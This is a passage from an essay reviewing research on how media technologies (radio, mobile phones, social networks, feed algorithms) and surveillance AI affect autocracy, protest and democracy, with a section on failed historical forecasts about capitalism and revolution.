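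Engineers had put the transmitters near big cities, so reception was not random. Some other feature of the well-served districts might explain why the Nazis did worse there in 1930, but it is hard to think of one that would also explain their larger gains there in 1933. Adena and colleagues also tested 120 relationships that political broadcasts could not have caused, such as links between radio signals and earlier votes, and found no more apparent effects than chance would produce. The estimate for 1933 is less secure than the one for 1930 because the Nazis were arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings during the 1933 campaign, and may have done so more in places with good reception.

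Radio was not the main reason for the Nazis' rise, since their vote grew sevenfold between 1928 and 1930 while the broadcasts were against them. Hitler became chancellor through negotiations among politicians, just after his party had lost votes. Radio may have mattered more in March 1933, when the Nazis and their nationalist allies won about 52%. Without the 2.9 points attributed to radio, they might have missed a majority. But the law that let Hitler rule without parliament needed two-thirds of the votes. He got them by excluding the Communist deputies and winning over the Catholic Centre Party, which he might have managed without a majority.

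The republic's radio served the government and excluded two large parties, so the results for 1930 and 1932 should not be treated as evidence for a free press. In the second half of 1932, the government put the regional stations under the interior ministry and ordered all of them to carry a daily "Government Hour". Government control of radio weakened the Nazis while their opponents were in office, but it also meant that Hitler inherited a centralised system already run on ministers' orders. The Nazis then used the same transmitters, often to reach the same listeners.

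Once the Nazis were in power, their broadcasts helped them recruit party members. Later in the 1930s, people in towns with better reception sent more anti-Semitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and more Jews from those towns were deported before 1942, often after neighbours denounced them. The effect was strongest in towns whose inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death, six centuries earlier. In towns where Jews had lived at that time without being attacked, the propaganda reduced both letters and deportations. This suggests that the broadcasts worked partly by persuasion, because only letting people know that they could attack Jews without punishment would not have reduced hostility anywhere.

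### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda led the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which The Journalist's Resource describes as a key outlet for the Hutu-led government, encouraged listeners to take part. RTLM was nominally a private company, but that did not make it independent of those in power.

Rwanda's hills blocked the station's signal in some villages but not in others nearby. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used these differences to estimate how much the broadcasts increased participation in the killings, which he measured by later prosecutions. He attributes roughly 10% of the violence, or about 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Much of this effect was indirect, because broadcasts in one village also drew people in neighbouring villages into the militias. He estimates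 that this spillover caused more militia violence than hearing the station directly.

The main objection is that good reception does not mean people listened to RTLM. Many rural households had no radio, and those that did could listen to other stations. If people in villages with good reception did not listen to RTLM much, something else about those villages must explain the difference. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators and argued in 2007 that most of them had joined after officials, soldiers or neighbours recruited them in person. Perpetrators may not know or admit what influenced them, but their accounts fit the large indirect effects better than the idea that broadcasts directly prompted listeners to kill. The estimate of 10% is plausible, though much less certain than the German results, which use a change in what one set of stations broadcast.

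### Phones, networks and protest

A radio station has one owner and many listeners, whereas anyone with a phone can send messages as well as receive them. This was one reason people initially hoped the internet would favour freedom.

Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei tested a version of this idea in *Liberation Technology* (2020). They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares and compared mobile phone coverage with protests between 1998 and 2012. Coverage spread more slowly where storms are frequent, because lightning damages phone masts and their power supply, so they could compare areas where coverage differed for reasons that had little to do with politics. Phones made protest more common mainly during economic downturns. In a sharp downturn, protests increased by perhaps 10–20% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none.

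In surveys, people with coverage were also more likely to report that they had protested in bad times, which suggests that phones do more than help journalists hear about protests. Lightning may also have slowed the spread of electricity and other equipment, so the effect might not come from phones alone. Even so, the timing fits well with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that people have less to lose by revolting during a recession, and phones seem to help people protest at such times.

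Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, Russia's largest social network, in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020). Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006, and many of its first users were fellow students at St Petersburg State University. Cities that happened to send more students there while Durov was enrolled adopted the network earlier. The economists compared these cities with ones that had sent students a few years earlier or later. When Russians protested against a disputed election in December 2011, a city with 10% more VK users had about 19% more protesters.

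VK seems to have done this by helping people who were already angry to agree on a time and place, rather than by turning people against the government. Just before the protests, support for the government was, if anything, higher where more people used VK. The help with coordination may explain why the effect appeared only in large cities, where people are less likely to know each other. China's censors appear to have reached a similar conclusion. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that the censors left up much harsh criticism of the government but deleted posts that might bring crowds together.

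Easier coordination can help armed groups as well as peaceful protesters. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found in 2013 that African areas with phone coverage had more armed violence. In Iraq, however, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found in 2015 that new phone masts reduced insurgent attacks, most likely because residents could inform on insurgents without being seen.

More protest has not led to more success either. Erica Chenoweth, whose earlier work found that about half of non-violent campaigns succeeded, calculated in 2020 that the rate had fallen to about a third since 2010. Governments have learned to use the same networks to watch and mislead protesters. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that movements used to spend months organising a big march, and that the organisation they built then helped them to negotiate and change tactics. A movement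 that gathers a crowd within a week may lack that organisation and not know what to do next. Success rates could have fallen for other reasons too, but the decline suggests that the number of protests is a poor measure of progress towards free government.

### Trust in government

Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya's *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021) combines surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for people to use the internet comfortably on a phone. When a region went from no 3G to full coverage, confidence in the government fell by roughly six percentage points.

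This was partly because people learned the truth. Real corruption scandals, including those the Panama Papers exposed in 2016, led to a larger increase in regions with 3G in people's belief that their government was corrupt. The effect was largest where the government controlled the newspapers and television but not the internet. Confidence did not fall where the government censored the internet.

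In Europe, the spread of 3G shifted votes from governing parties to populists, who claim to represent ordinary people against a corrupt elite. Moderate opposition parties did not gain. The economists estimate that a decade of 3G expansion raised the vote share of right-wing populists by between four and five percentage points, and that of left-wing populists by slightly less. Phone companies extended 3G to richer regions first, which could have biased the estimates, but the results were similar when the economists used lightning to predict coverage.

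Voters who remove corrupt governments are using elections as intended, so this is partly good news for democracy. Populists differ widely, and few have weakened democracy as much as Hungary's government did under Viktor Orbán. The pattern gives some support to Noah Smith's fear that cheap information harms open societies more than closed ones, since an uncensored internet reduced trust in governments and a censored one did not. But elected governments have survived long periods of low trust.

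### An experiment in Beijing

Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether giving people a way around censorship is enough to change their minds about their government. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) reports their field experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some students a free tool that let them visit blocked websites for 18 months, and gave a control group nothing. Because they assigned access at random, they did not have to rely on chance differences in geography.

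Access alone changed very little. Nearly half the students who were offered the tool did not use it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. To encourage them to look, Chen and Yang offered some of the students small payments over four months for correct answers to news quizzes. The answers were easiest to find in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, which China blocks.

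These students went on reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They learned more about events that Chinese media had left out, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. More of them planned to leave China, and they were more willing to pay for the tool when free access ended. They had evidently underestimated how useful uncensored news would be to them until they read it.

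The students passed on little of what they learned to their roommates. Using these figures in a simple model, Chen and Yang concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many people had the means to avoid it. Students at good universities in the capital are not typical of people in China, and they reported what they believed and planned to do, not whether they would join a protest. But we might expect such students to be more curious than most people about foreign news.

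Events can sometimes encourage people to use blocked sites without the payments that Chen and Yang needed. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, many users found ways around the censors to get their photographs back. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts showed in 2018 that this also led them to Twitter, Facebook and other sites that China had blocked for years. Censorship that most people hardly notice is therefore probably safer for a government than a sudden ban on something they enjoy.

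### Owners and algorithms

Russia has since repeated the German pattern with newer media. During the 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya estimated in 2011 that access to NTV reduced the governing party's vote by about nine percentage points. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001, and the channel became loyal to the government.

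VK, which had once helped protesters find each other, also came under the control of allies of the government they were protesting against. Durov said that the security service had demanded personal data about people organising protests in Ukraine, and that he had refused. He lost his job as head of the company in 2014 and left the country. Companies connected to Gazprom gained control of VK in 2021. Since September 2025, Russian law has required new phones to come with Max, a messaging service that VK developed with government support. Letting ordinary people send messages did not protect VK from this takeover, because someone still owned the company and its servers.

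Whoever controls a social network can also influence users without banning anyone, by choosing which posts they see first. In an experiment that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, about 1,250 Americans used a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X, formerly Twitter, for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Seeing fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic principles made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them cooler by a similar amount. These effects were small and may not last, but the researchers moved opinion in both directions by reordering posts on the same website.

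In another experiment, reported in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Zhuravskaya assigned about 5,000 American users in 2023 to see posts either in order of time or in the order that X's algorithm selected. People who switched to the algorithm for seven weeks became somewhat more conservative on several current issues, though they did not change party. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this, probably because users kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through it. This may also explain why researchers who turned off Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms during the 2020 election found no effect on users' opinions.

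The experiment does not show that Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022 caused the conservative slant. Twitter's own researchers had found that in 2020 its algorithm already boosted right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries they studied.

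## Predictions that failed, and why

Many early enthusiasts thought that no government or owner could control the internet. In February 1996, John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told the governments of the industrial world that they had no sovereignty online. He wrote that China, Russia, the United States and others were putting up "guard posts" at the borders of cyberspace, but that these would stop working once digital media covered the world. Digital media now cover most of the world, and China's controls are far stronger than they were in 1996.

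Bill Clinton said in March 2000 that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. He was asking Congress for permanent normal trade relations with China, so he had a reason to sound confident. He was more careful elsewhere in the speech, saying that joining the World Trade Organization would not make China free overnight but should move it in the right direction.

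Barlow and Clinton judged the internet by its design. Its engineers had built it to send data by another route when one fails, and the activist John Gilmore said in 1993 that it treats censorship as damage and routes around it. But most of China's traffic with the outside world passes through a few gateways that state companies run, and websites inside the country need a licence. Barlow and Clinton also assumed that people would seek out whatever the censors blocked, but most of the students in Chen and Yang's Beijing study did not do so until someone paid them.

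### The end of capitalism

In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels claimed that the modern worker sinks deeper into poverty as industry advances. Marx was more guarded in *Capital* (1867), where he wrote that the worker's situation must get worse whether his pay is high or low. He argued that growth raises wages at first, but employers respond by buying machines, and the workers they dismiss compete for the remaining jobs and keep wages down. He predicted that ownership would become concentrated in fewer hands until the workers organised and took over.

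By Allen's figures, British real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, whereas Marx forecast that workers' misery would worsen. Machines did ruin some trades, as he said, but new investment created jobs faster than machines destroyed them. He was right that companies would get bigger and that slumps would recur. *Capital* also describes at length the laws that limited factory hours, and in 1872 Marx told an audience in Amsterdam that workers in Britain and America might reach their goals peacefully. But he never worked out how such reforms would affect his forecast.

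The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that he did not think capitalism could survive. He expected its own success to destroy it. Salaried research teams would make invention routine, leaving entrepreneurs with nothing to do, and shareholders would not fight for property they had never managed. Prosperity would also support a growing class of intellectuals hostile to the system. Governments did grow, but new companies kept overtaking old ones, and few of today's largest technology companies existed in 1942. Schumpeter added that a century is a "short run" in such matters, which makes his forecast very hard to refute.

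In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, made claims that are much easier to check. He thought that executives, technicians, officials and soldiers were taking power from capitalists everywhere, and that a few super-states would divide the world. He listed nine signs that capitalism had entered its final years, including mass unemployment, unmanageable debt, idle savings, a permanent farm depression, and inventions that companies dared not use because they would put too many people out of work. In a condensed version with the same title, written for the magazine *Partisan Review* (1941), he wrote that capitalism was already half gone worldwide.

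Burnham said that even total war would not end mass unemployment in the United States. Unemployment there fell from about 15% in 1940 to just over 1% in 1944, when American factories built around 96,000 aircraft. Nearly all his economic evidence came from a single decade, the worst that industrial capitalism had known.

Orwell, in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, an essay of 1946, compared the dates of Burnham's other predictions with the news at the time.

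| Written | Prediction | News at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany will win, and will not attack the Soviet Union before defeating Britain | Germany had conquered much of western Europe | Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941 and lost |
| Late 1941 | The Soviet Union is breaking apart | German troops were outside Moscow | The Soviet army drove them back |
| Early 1944 | The Soviet Union will help Japan avoid total defeat | The two countries had just signed a treaty | The Soviet Union attacked Japan in August 1945 |
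| Winter 1944–45 | The Soviet Union will conquer all of Eurasia | Soviet troops were advancing fast while the western Allies were held up | Soviet control stopped in central Europe |

Orwell concluded that Burnham was each time predicting "a continuation of the thing that is happening". He blamed this on power worship, which is hard to prove, since a writer who hated Hitler could have made the same mistake. His more useful criticism was that writers like Burnham expect change to come faster and more completely than it does, and so get the timing wrong even when they are right about its direction.

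In the same essay, Orwell described capitalism as "obviously doomed". Crooked Timber's *say what you will about stalin he was no babbit* (2008) suggests that this was typical, because many who attacked Burnham's book accepted its premise that capitalism and liberal democracy were finished. Orwell also predicted that the Soviet regime would either democratize or perish. Both happened to some degree between 1989 and 1991, but he had given no date and allowed for two outcomes.

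### Overtaking dates

American students learned for decades that the Soviet economy would soon be the world's largest. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), Paul Samuelson estimated in his 1961 textbook that Soviet output was about half of America's and predicted that it would overtake between 1984 and 1997. In the 1980 edition, he moved those dates to 2002 and 2012. Campbell McConnell's rival textbook put Soviet output at half of America's in 1963 and growing two to three times as fast, but the 1990 edition still put it at half.

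Anyone could have caught the error with simple arithmetic. Soviet output had to grow about three percentage points a year faster than American output to double relative to it by 1984, or about two points faster to do so by 1997. At those rates, it would have reached between 72% and 89% of American output by 1980. Levy and Peart (2011) found in *Soviet growth and American textbooks* that the textbooks kept reporting faster Soviet growth for two decades without changing the ratio between the two economies.

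David Levy and Sandra Peart attribute this partly to a diagram called the production possibilities frontier, which shows the most an economy can produce of two goods, such as guns and butter. Samuelson placed the Soviet economy on the frontier, and so assumed it wasted nothing. A country that wastes nothing and invests more than its rival should grow faster. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner were further to the left than Samuelson, but they described Soviet institutions in more detail and did not make his mistake.

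In *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, a post on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan blames left-wing sympathies instead. He notes that the 1989 edition of Samuelson's textbook still said a socialist command economy could "function and even thrive". Caplan wants a test that includes openly right-wing economists, and he has a point, because Levy and Peart's comparison of ideology with method covers only five textbook authors.

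The economist Brad DeLong considers the forecasts that Soviet output would catch up with American output a reasonable use of growth theory. His reasoning is that it would catch up if the Soviet Union accumulated capital faster and its inefficiency stayed constant. Caplan responds to him in Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*. In the standard version of the theory, where capital earns a third of income, doubling the share of output that a country invests eventually raises its output by only about 41%, which would take Soviet output from 50% of the American level to 71%. Soviet efficiency also fell further behind.

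Economists had some warning at the time. Nutter (1959) estimated that Soviet industrial output had grown five- or sixfold between 1913 and 1955, but cautioned that quality had not generally improved as it had in most Western countries.

### A wave that few expected

Political scientists made the opposite mistake about democracy. In *Will More Countries Become Democratic?*, Samuel Huntington (1984) noted that his colleagues' mood closely followed events. They were hopeful about new democracies in the 1950s, gloomy once many had collapsed, and cautiously hopeful again by the early 1980s. He concluded that, with a few exceptions, democracy might have reached its limits. He cited Soviet power, poverty, violence and unreceptive cultures, and thought democracy had almost no chance in eastern Europe.

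Within seven years, nearly all of the Soviet Union's eastern European allies had held competitive elections. In *How Countries Democratize*, Huntington counted more than thirty countries that became democratic between 1974 and 1990. His main error was to treat Soviet policy as fixed. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and chose not to send troops when communist governments began to fall.

Other causes were already visible in 1984. Huntington, in *Democracy Third Wave*, later gave much weight to the Catholic Church, which had turned from defending existing governments to opposing dictators after the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s. Most of the countries that became democratic in the 1970s and 1980s were Catholic. He also admitted that social scientists could not reliably predict whether the wave would continue. The wave was already slowing by 1997. Diamond (1997) found that the share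 of countries that were liberal democracies was the same as in 1991, and warned that a reversal was possible.

### Why revolutions surprise people

Huntington also could not have known how many east Europeans would oppose their governments once it felt safe. People under a harsh government often misrepresent their political views in public, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that this is why revolutions surprise even their leaders.

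Kuran notes that Lenin, speaking in Switzerland early in 1917, said his generation would be dead before the revolution came. The tsar fell within weeks. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah could be overthrown, and in December 1978 Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take the ayatollah when his French visa ran out in April.

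In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of hiding what they think. Open opposition becomes safer as more people join it. Granovetter (1978) had already used this idea to explain riots. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two countries each have ten people, all of whom dislike their government. The first person to oppose it openly faces a penalty of 10, and the penalty falls by 1 for each person who has already joined. People speak out when the distress of pretending to support the government is at least as great as the penalty.

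| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pretending, for each person | 9, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| Average cost | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Open opponents if the penalty starts at 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Open opponents if it starts at 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Open opponents if it starts at 8 | 10 | 10 |

With a penalty of 10, everyone in both countries looks loyal. If the governments relax the penalty to 9, two people in Country A speak out. That lowers the penalty to 7, two more join, and soon everyone speaks out. In Country B, only one person speaks out, which lowers the penalty to 8. The others stay quiet because they would each suffer 8 for speaking out but only 7 for pretending. Country B's government survives, even though its people are unhappier on average.

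In a similar example of Kuran's own, a revolution at first starts only if people come to believe that more than half the country supports the opposition. If the opposition then becomes better at rewarding its supporters, perhaps with foreign money, the threshold falls to 20%. Nobody opposes the government openly in either case, so an outside observer sees no difference.

Kuran's model explains why relaxing repression can endanger a ruler, as it did Louis XVI and the Shah, who had allowed more press freedom and open trials. Marx expected misery to produce revolt, in which case the countries that industrialized first should have had communist revolutions first. Kuran argues that this theory has a gap, because miserable people may stay quiet until they expect others to act. He cites research by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between discontent and collective violence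 in France between 1830 and 1960.

Chance can decide when a revolution starts. On the first day of the Russian uprising, food queues, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and a Women's Day march happened to fill the same streets. Afterwards, people who had been silent revealed their grievances, and some exaggerated how early they had turned against the regime. This gave historians plenty of evidence that the revolution was inevitable, though nobody could have seen most of it beforehand.

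Kuran applied the theory to the events of 1989 in *Now out of Never*. The theory cannot predict when a revolution will happen, yet it can explain almost any surprise afterwards. In *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, Slee (2012) traces the idea that Facebook and Twitter caused the Arab uprisings of 2011 back to models like these, and argues that commentators lost important things in going from the models to that claim.

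Researchers can measure some hidden opinion with list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. A second, randomly chosen group gets the same list without the sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' average answers shows how common that view is. In a 2024 study by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, support for China's Communist Party exceeded 90% when people were asked directly, but was between 50% and 70% in list experiments. These figures don't measure how many people would act, or how many others would have to act before they did.

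### People who were right

Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells them, so machines and raw materials have no market prices. Planners then cannot tell whether steel is worth more in a bridge or a tractor. Soviet planners did struggle with this problem, so his argument was more than a lucky guess. But he gave no date, and few people who accepted his claim that a socialist economy could not calculate at all would have expected one to last seventy years and launch the first satellite.

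Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* (1835) that equality had been advancing in Europe for seven hundred years and would continue to advance. He also foresaw that America and Russia would each hold power over half the world. Like Burnham, he extended a trend, though his covered centuries instead of months. This method did not always work, and in the same book he wrongly judged that the American federal government was steadily losing power.

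In January 1848 Tocqueville warned the French parliament that it was sleeping on a volcano, and a revolution broke out within a month. He admitted in his *Recollections* that he had been less alarmed than he sounded and had not expected the revolution that came.

Other successful forecasts were only partly right. In a 1970 essay, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether his country would survive until 1984. He thought a war with China would destroy it, but it broke up in 1991 without one. The French demographer Emmanuel Todd had better evidence for the decline he predicted in *The Final Fall* (1976). He noticed that Soviet infant mortality was rising, a sign of trouble that official growth figures did not show.

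Hindsight makes it harder to judge forecasters fairly. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When later asked to recall their estimates, most of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Many people also misremember Angell as having said that war was impossible. Researchers need all of a person's forecasts, including the forgotten ones, to separate skill from luck.

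### Can anyone do better?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that what people know strongly affects what happens, and that we can't predict what we will know in future, because knowing a discovery in advance would mean we had already made it.

Popper's argument rules out a complete forecast of history, but it leaves room for narrower predictions. Engineers can expect batteries to get cheaper without knowing how, and Popper accepted that economists could predict what would follow under stated conditions. His argument also doesn't explain most of the failures described here. Burnham, for example, could have realised that a huge war would create jobs without foreseeing any invention.

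Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, some of which assumed recent trends would continue. Specialists did hardly better than well-read people from other fields. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially in long-range forecasts about their own subject.

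Tetlock's result complicates Orwell's criticism of Burnham, because simple rules that extended a trend predicted better than experts did. But those rules worked on average, over many questions and mostly for a few years ahead. Burnham predicted a new age from a few months of military success or a decade of depression, and he was nearly certain each time.

In forecasting tournaments from 2011, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found people who consistently forecast much better than average. These "superforecasters" updated their estimates often and in small steps, but most of the questions they answered concerned events less than a year away. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders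 would change. No comparable record exists for predictions about how a new technology will affect a political system.

### From failed pessimism to optimism

Liberal societies have outlived many forecasts of their end, but these failed forecasts are weaker evidence of robustness than their number suggests. Marx, Schumpeter, Burnham and the textbook writers all overestimated central planning or underestimated markets, and the same few events proved them wrong. Suppose one theory gives liberal societies a 95% chance of surviving each major crisis, and another gives them 70%. If the failed forecasts amount to five separate tests, survival is about 4.6 times as likely under the first theory as under the second. If they amount to only two, it is about 1.8 times as likely.

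Some of those tests were also close. If Gat is right that the liberal side won the world wars mainly because the United States was so large, Burnham's 1940 forecast failed partly by luck. If Germany had gained control of Europe, historians would probably count the liberal optimists' predictions among the failures.

Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance for German workers in 1883 and pensions in 1889, largely to draw them away from the socialists. To the extent that fear of revolution produced such reforms, Marx's prediction of revolution helped to prevent one. Optimists who dismiss every warning because earlier ones failed may discourage the kind of response that helped prevent the predicted harm.

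Pessimists have sometimes been right, too. Rosa Luxemburg, a Marxist who supported the Russian Revolution, wrote from a German prison in 1918 that without elections and a free press, public life in Russia would die out and a few party leaders would rule. This happened within a few years. Many Europeans who despaired of democracy in the early 1930s were also right about their own countries for the next decade or more.

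The failed predictions are better evidence against particular arguments than for optimism in general. Wages under private ownership did not stay down as Marx expected, and the Soviet planned economy did not overtake the American market economy. A forecast of decline that relies on either argument should be much less convincing now than it was in 1941, but one that relies on a different mechanism has not yet been tested in the same way.

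## How governments and campaigns use AI now

Police forces, ministries and election campaigns already use AI, so we have some evidence of its political effects as well as forecasts. Most of the causal evidence concerns facial recognition and other systems built for one task. The best data on governments end between 2019 and 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. We cannot learn from these data how rulers will use the most capable models of 2026, which can write, plan and carry out long tasks with little help.

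### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI and autocratic government can strengthen each other. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Among the contracts, they identified 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. In one of these, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

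When a prefecture, the level of government below a province, had about 18 more incidents of unrest than usual in a quarter, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more of these contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it.

A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, so the economists repeated the analysis using only the unrest that they could predict from the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local thunder, rain or wind affects whether a protest happens, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. The estimated effect was almost twice as large in this analysis.

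Agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer police, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, this could lower the cost of repression, because fewer officers on the street means fewer people who might refuse an order.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later protest, because police buy more where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually goes with unrest. Where police had previously bought one standard deviation more AI, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. The effect fell by more than half where they had bought both AI and cameras, but cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably isn't just due to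 well-run, modern cities having less unrest.

This part of the study is less certain than the first. In the simplest version, a range of two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from no reduction in protests to a halving. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so a prefecture that bought facial recognition may also have tightened control in other ways. The economists checked police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion, and neither explained the result. Even if the effect is real, fewer protests need not mean less discontent, because people may be hiding their views, as in Kuran's model.

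### What the suppliers gained

Contracts that followed unrest also helped the firms that won them. Within two years of its first such contract, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers, such as shops.

The likely reason is that a firm working for the police can train its software on data from far more faces than it could collect itself, and can reuse what it learns. The firms began to write more software for storing and managing data, which suggests that they had received a lot of it. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting as firms in places with similar unrest whose first contract came from another part of government, though exporters were rare in both groups.

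Most of the products counted were small improvements, and the program that sorted them by type of customer was right only about 72% of the time. When the economists compared police contracts with other government contracts and adjusted for firm and contract size, the police contracts' advantage fell from about ten products to four, and the margin of error included zero. They found no harm to other facial-recognition firms, but they could not check whether the contracts drew engineers away from other kinds of research.

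The study weakens one argument for the competition claim, that autocrats stifle invention because they fear it or steal its profits. In this case, the Chinese government paid for new technology because it wanted to control its people. However, the economists compared Chinese firms with each other, not with firms in democracies, so their results don't show that autocracy produces more innovation overall. They note that American military research also produced commercial inventions, including the internet. They also don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

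### Exports

Governments that cannot build such systems can buy them. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021 from company websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

| Average number of surveillance AI deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
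|---|---|---|
| From all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies, measured by number of deals. Strong democracies are generally richer and buy more of most advanced technologies. But autocracies and weak democracies buy more surveillance AI than we would expect from their imports of other advanced products, such as robots, especially when they buy from China. American exports show no such pattern.

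Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese systems in years of domestic unrest. They did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years, and strong democracies were not more likely to buy the systems during unrest. Purchases had not been rising beforehand, which makes it more likely that the unrest prompted them.

Democratic institutions in the buying countries tended to weaken around the time of the purchases, but a ruler who is already undermining courts and elections may buy cameras as part of the same effort. American firms might also hide sales to dictators. Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the United States, but the data would still miss deals that no firm announced and no reporter found.

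A country can import a technology that another government developed for political control and use it for the same purpose, so the findings count against the expectation that trade will spread liberal institutions.

### Does AI favour central control?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *The Atlantic* in 2018 that the Soviet Union failed partly because it sent all information to one place, where nobody could process it fast enough. A market economy spread the work among millions of people. AI can process huge amounts of information centrally, and machine learning generally improves with more data, so a government that ignores privacy and puts a billion people's records in one database could get better results than one that does not. Harari concluded that the old weakness of dictatorships "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century".

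Harari's warning is close to Oskar Lange's 1960s claim about computers. Harari did not test his idea, though the gains that Chinese firms made from police data support part of it.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, replies that an algorithm trained on figures that officials have falsified will repeat the errors. He, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace had also argued that biased algorithms do more harm where few people are free to point out mistakes. Farrell admits that these were only "plausibility claims", but he describes a study by Eddie Yang that tested a similar idea.

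Yang studied ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. He found that censorship makes the censor's own software less accurate. People who have learned to avoid dangerous subjects rarely write about them, so the model has few examples to learn from and may miss such posts in a crisis, when people start to speak openly. Adding more censored posts to the training data hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, improved the model considerably.

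In this case, China's censors could improve their tools by using posts from more open countries. Farrell infers that autocracies depend on freer societies for accurate information. This dependence is a weakness, but it doesn't stop them, because foreign posts are easy to collect. Yang's results also come from simulations, not from observing censors fail during an actual revolt.

Farrell's objection applies much more to software that predicts opinions than to software that recognises faces. Facial recognition can identify a person at a protest even if that person has never been honest about their politics. This may be why it seems to have reduced unrest in China even though the government still struggles to learn what people think.

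### Too many suspects or too few

Even if all the data were accurate, any system that predicts who is dangerous would still need a threshold for flagging people, as Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They call the resulting trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma: a low threshold catches innocent people and may anger them, while a high one misses real opponents.

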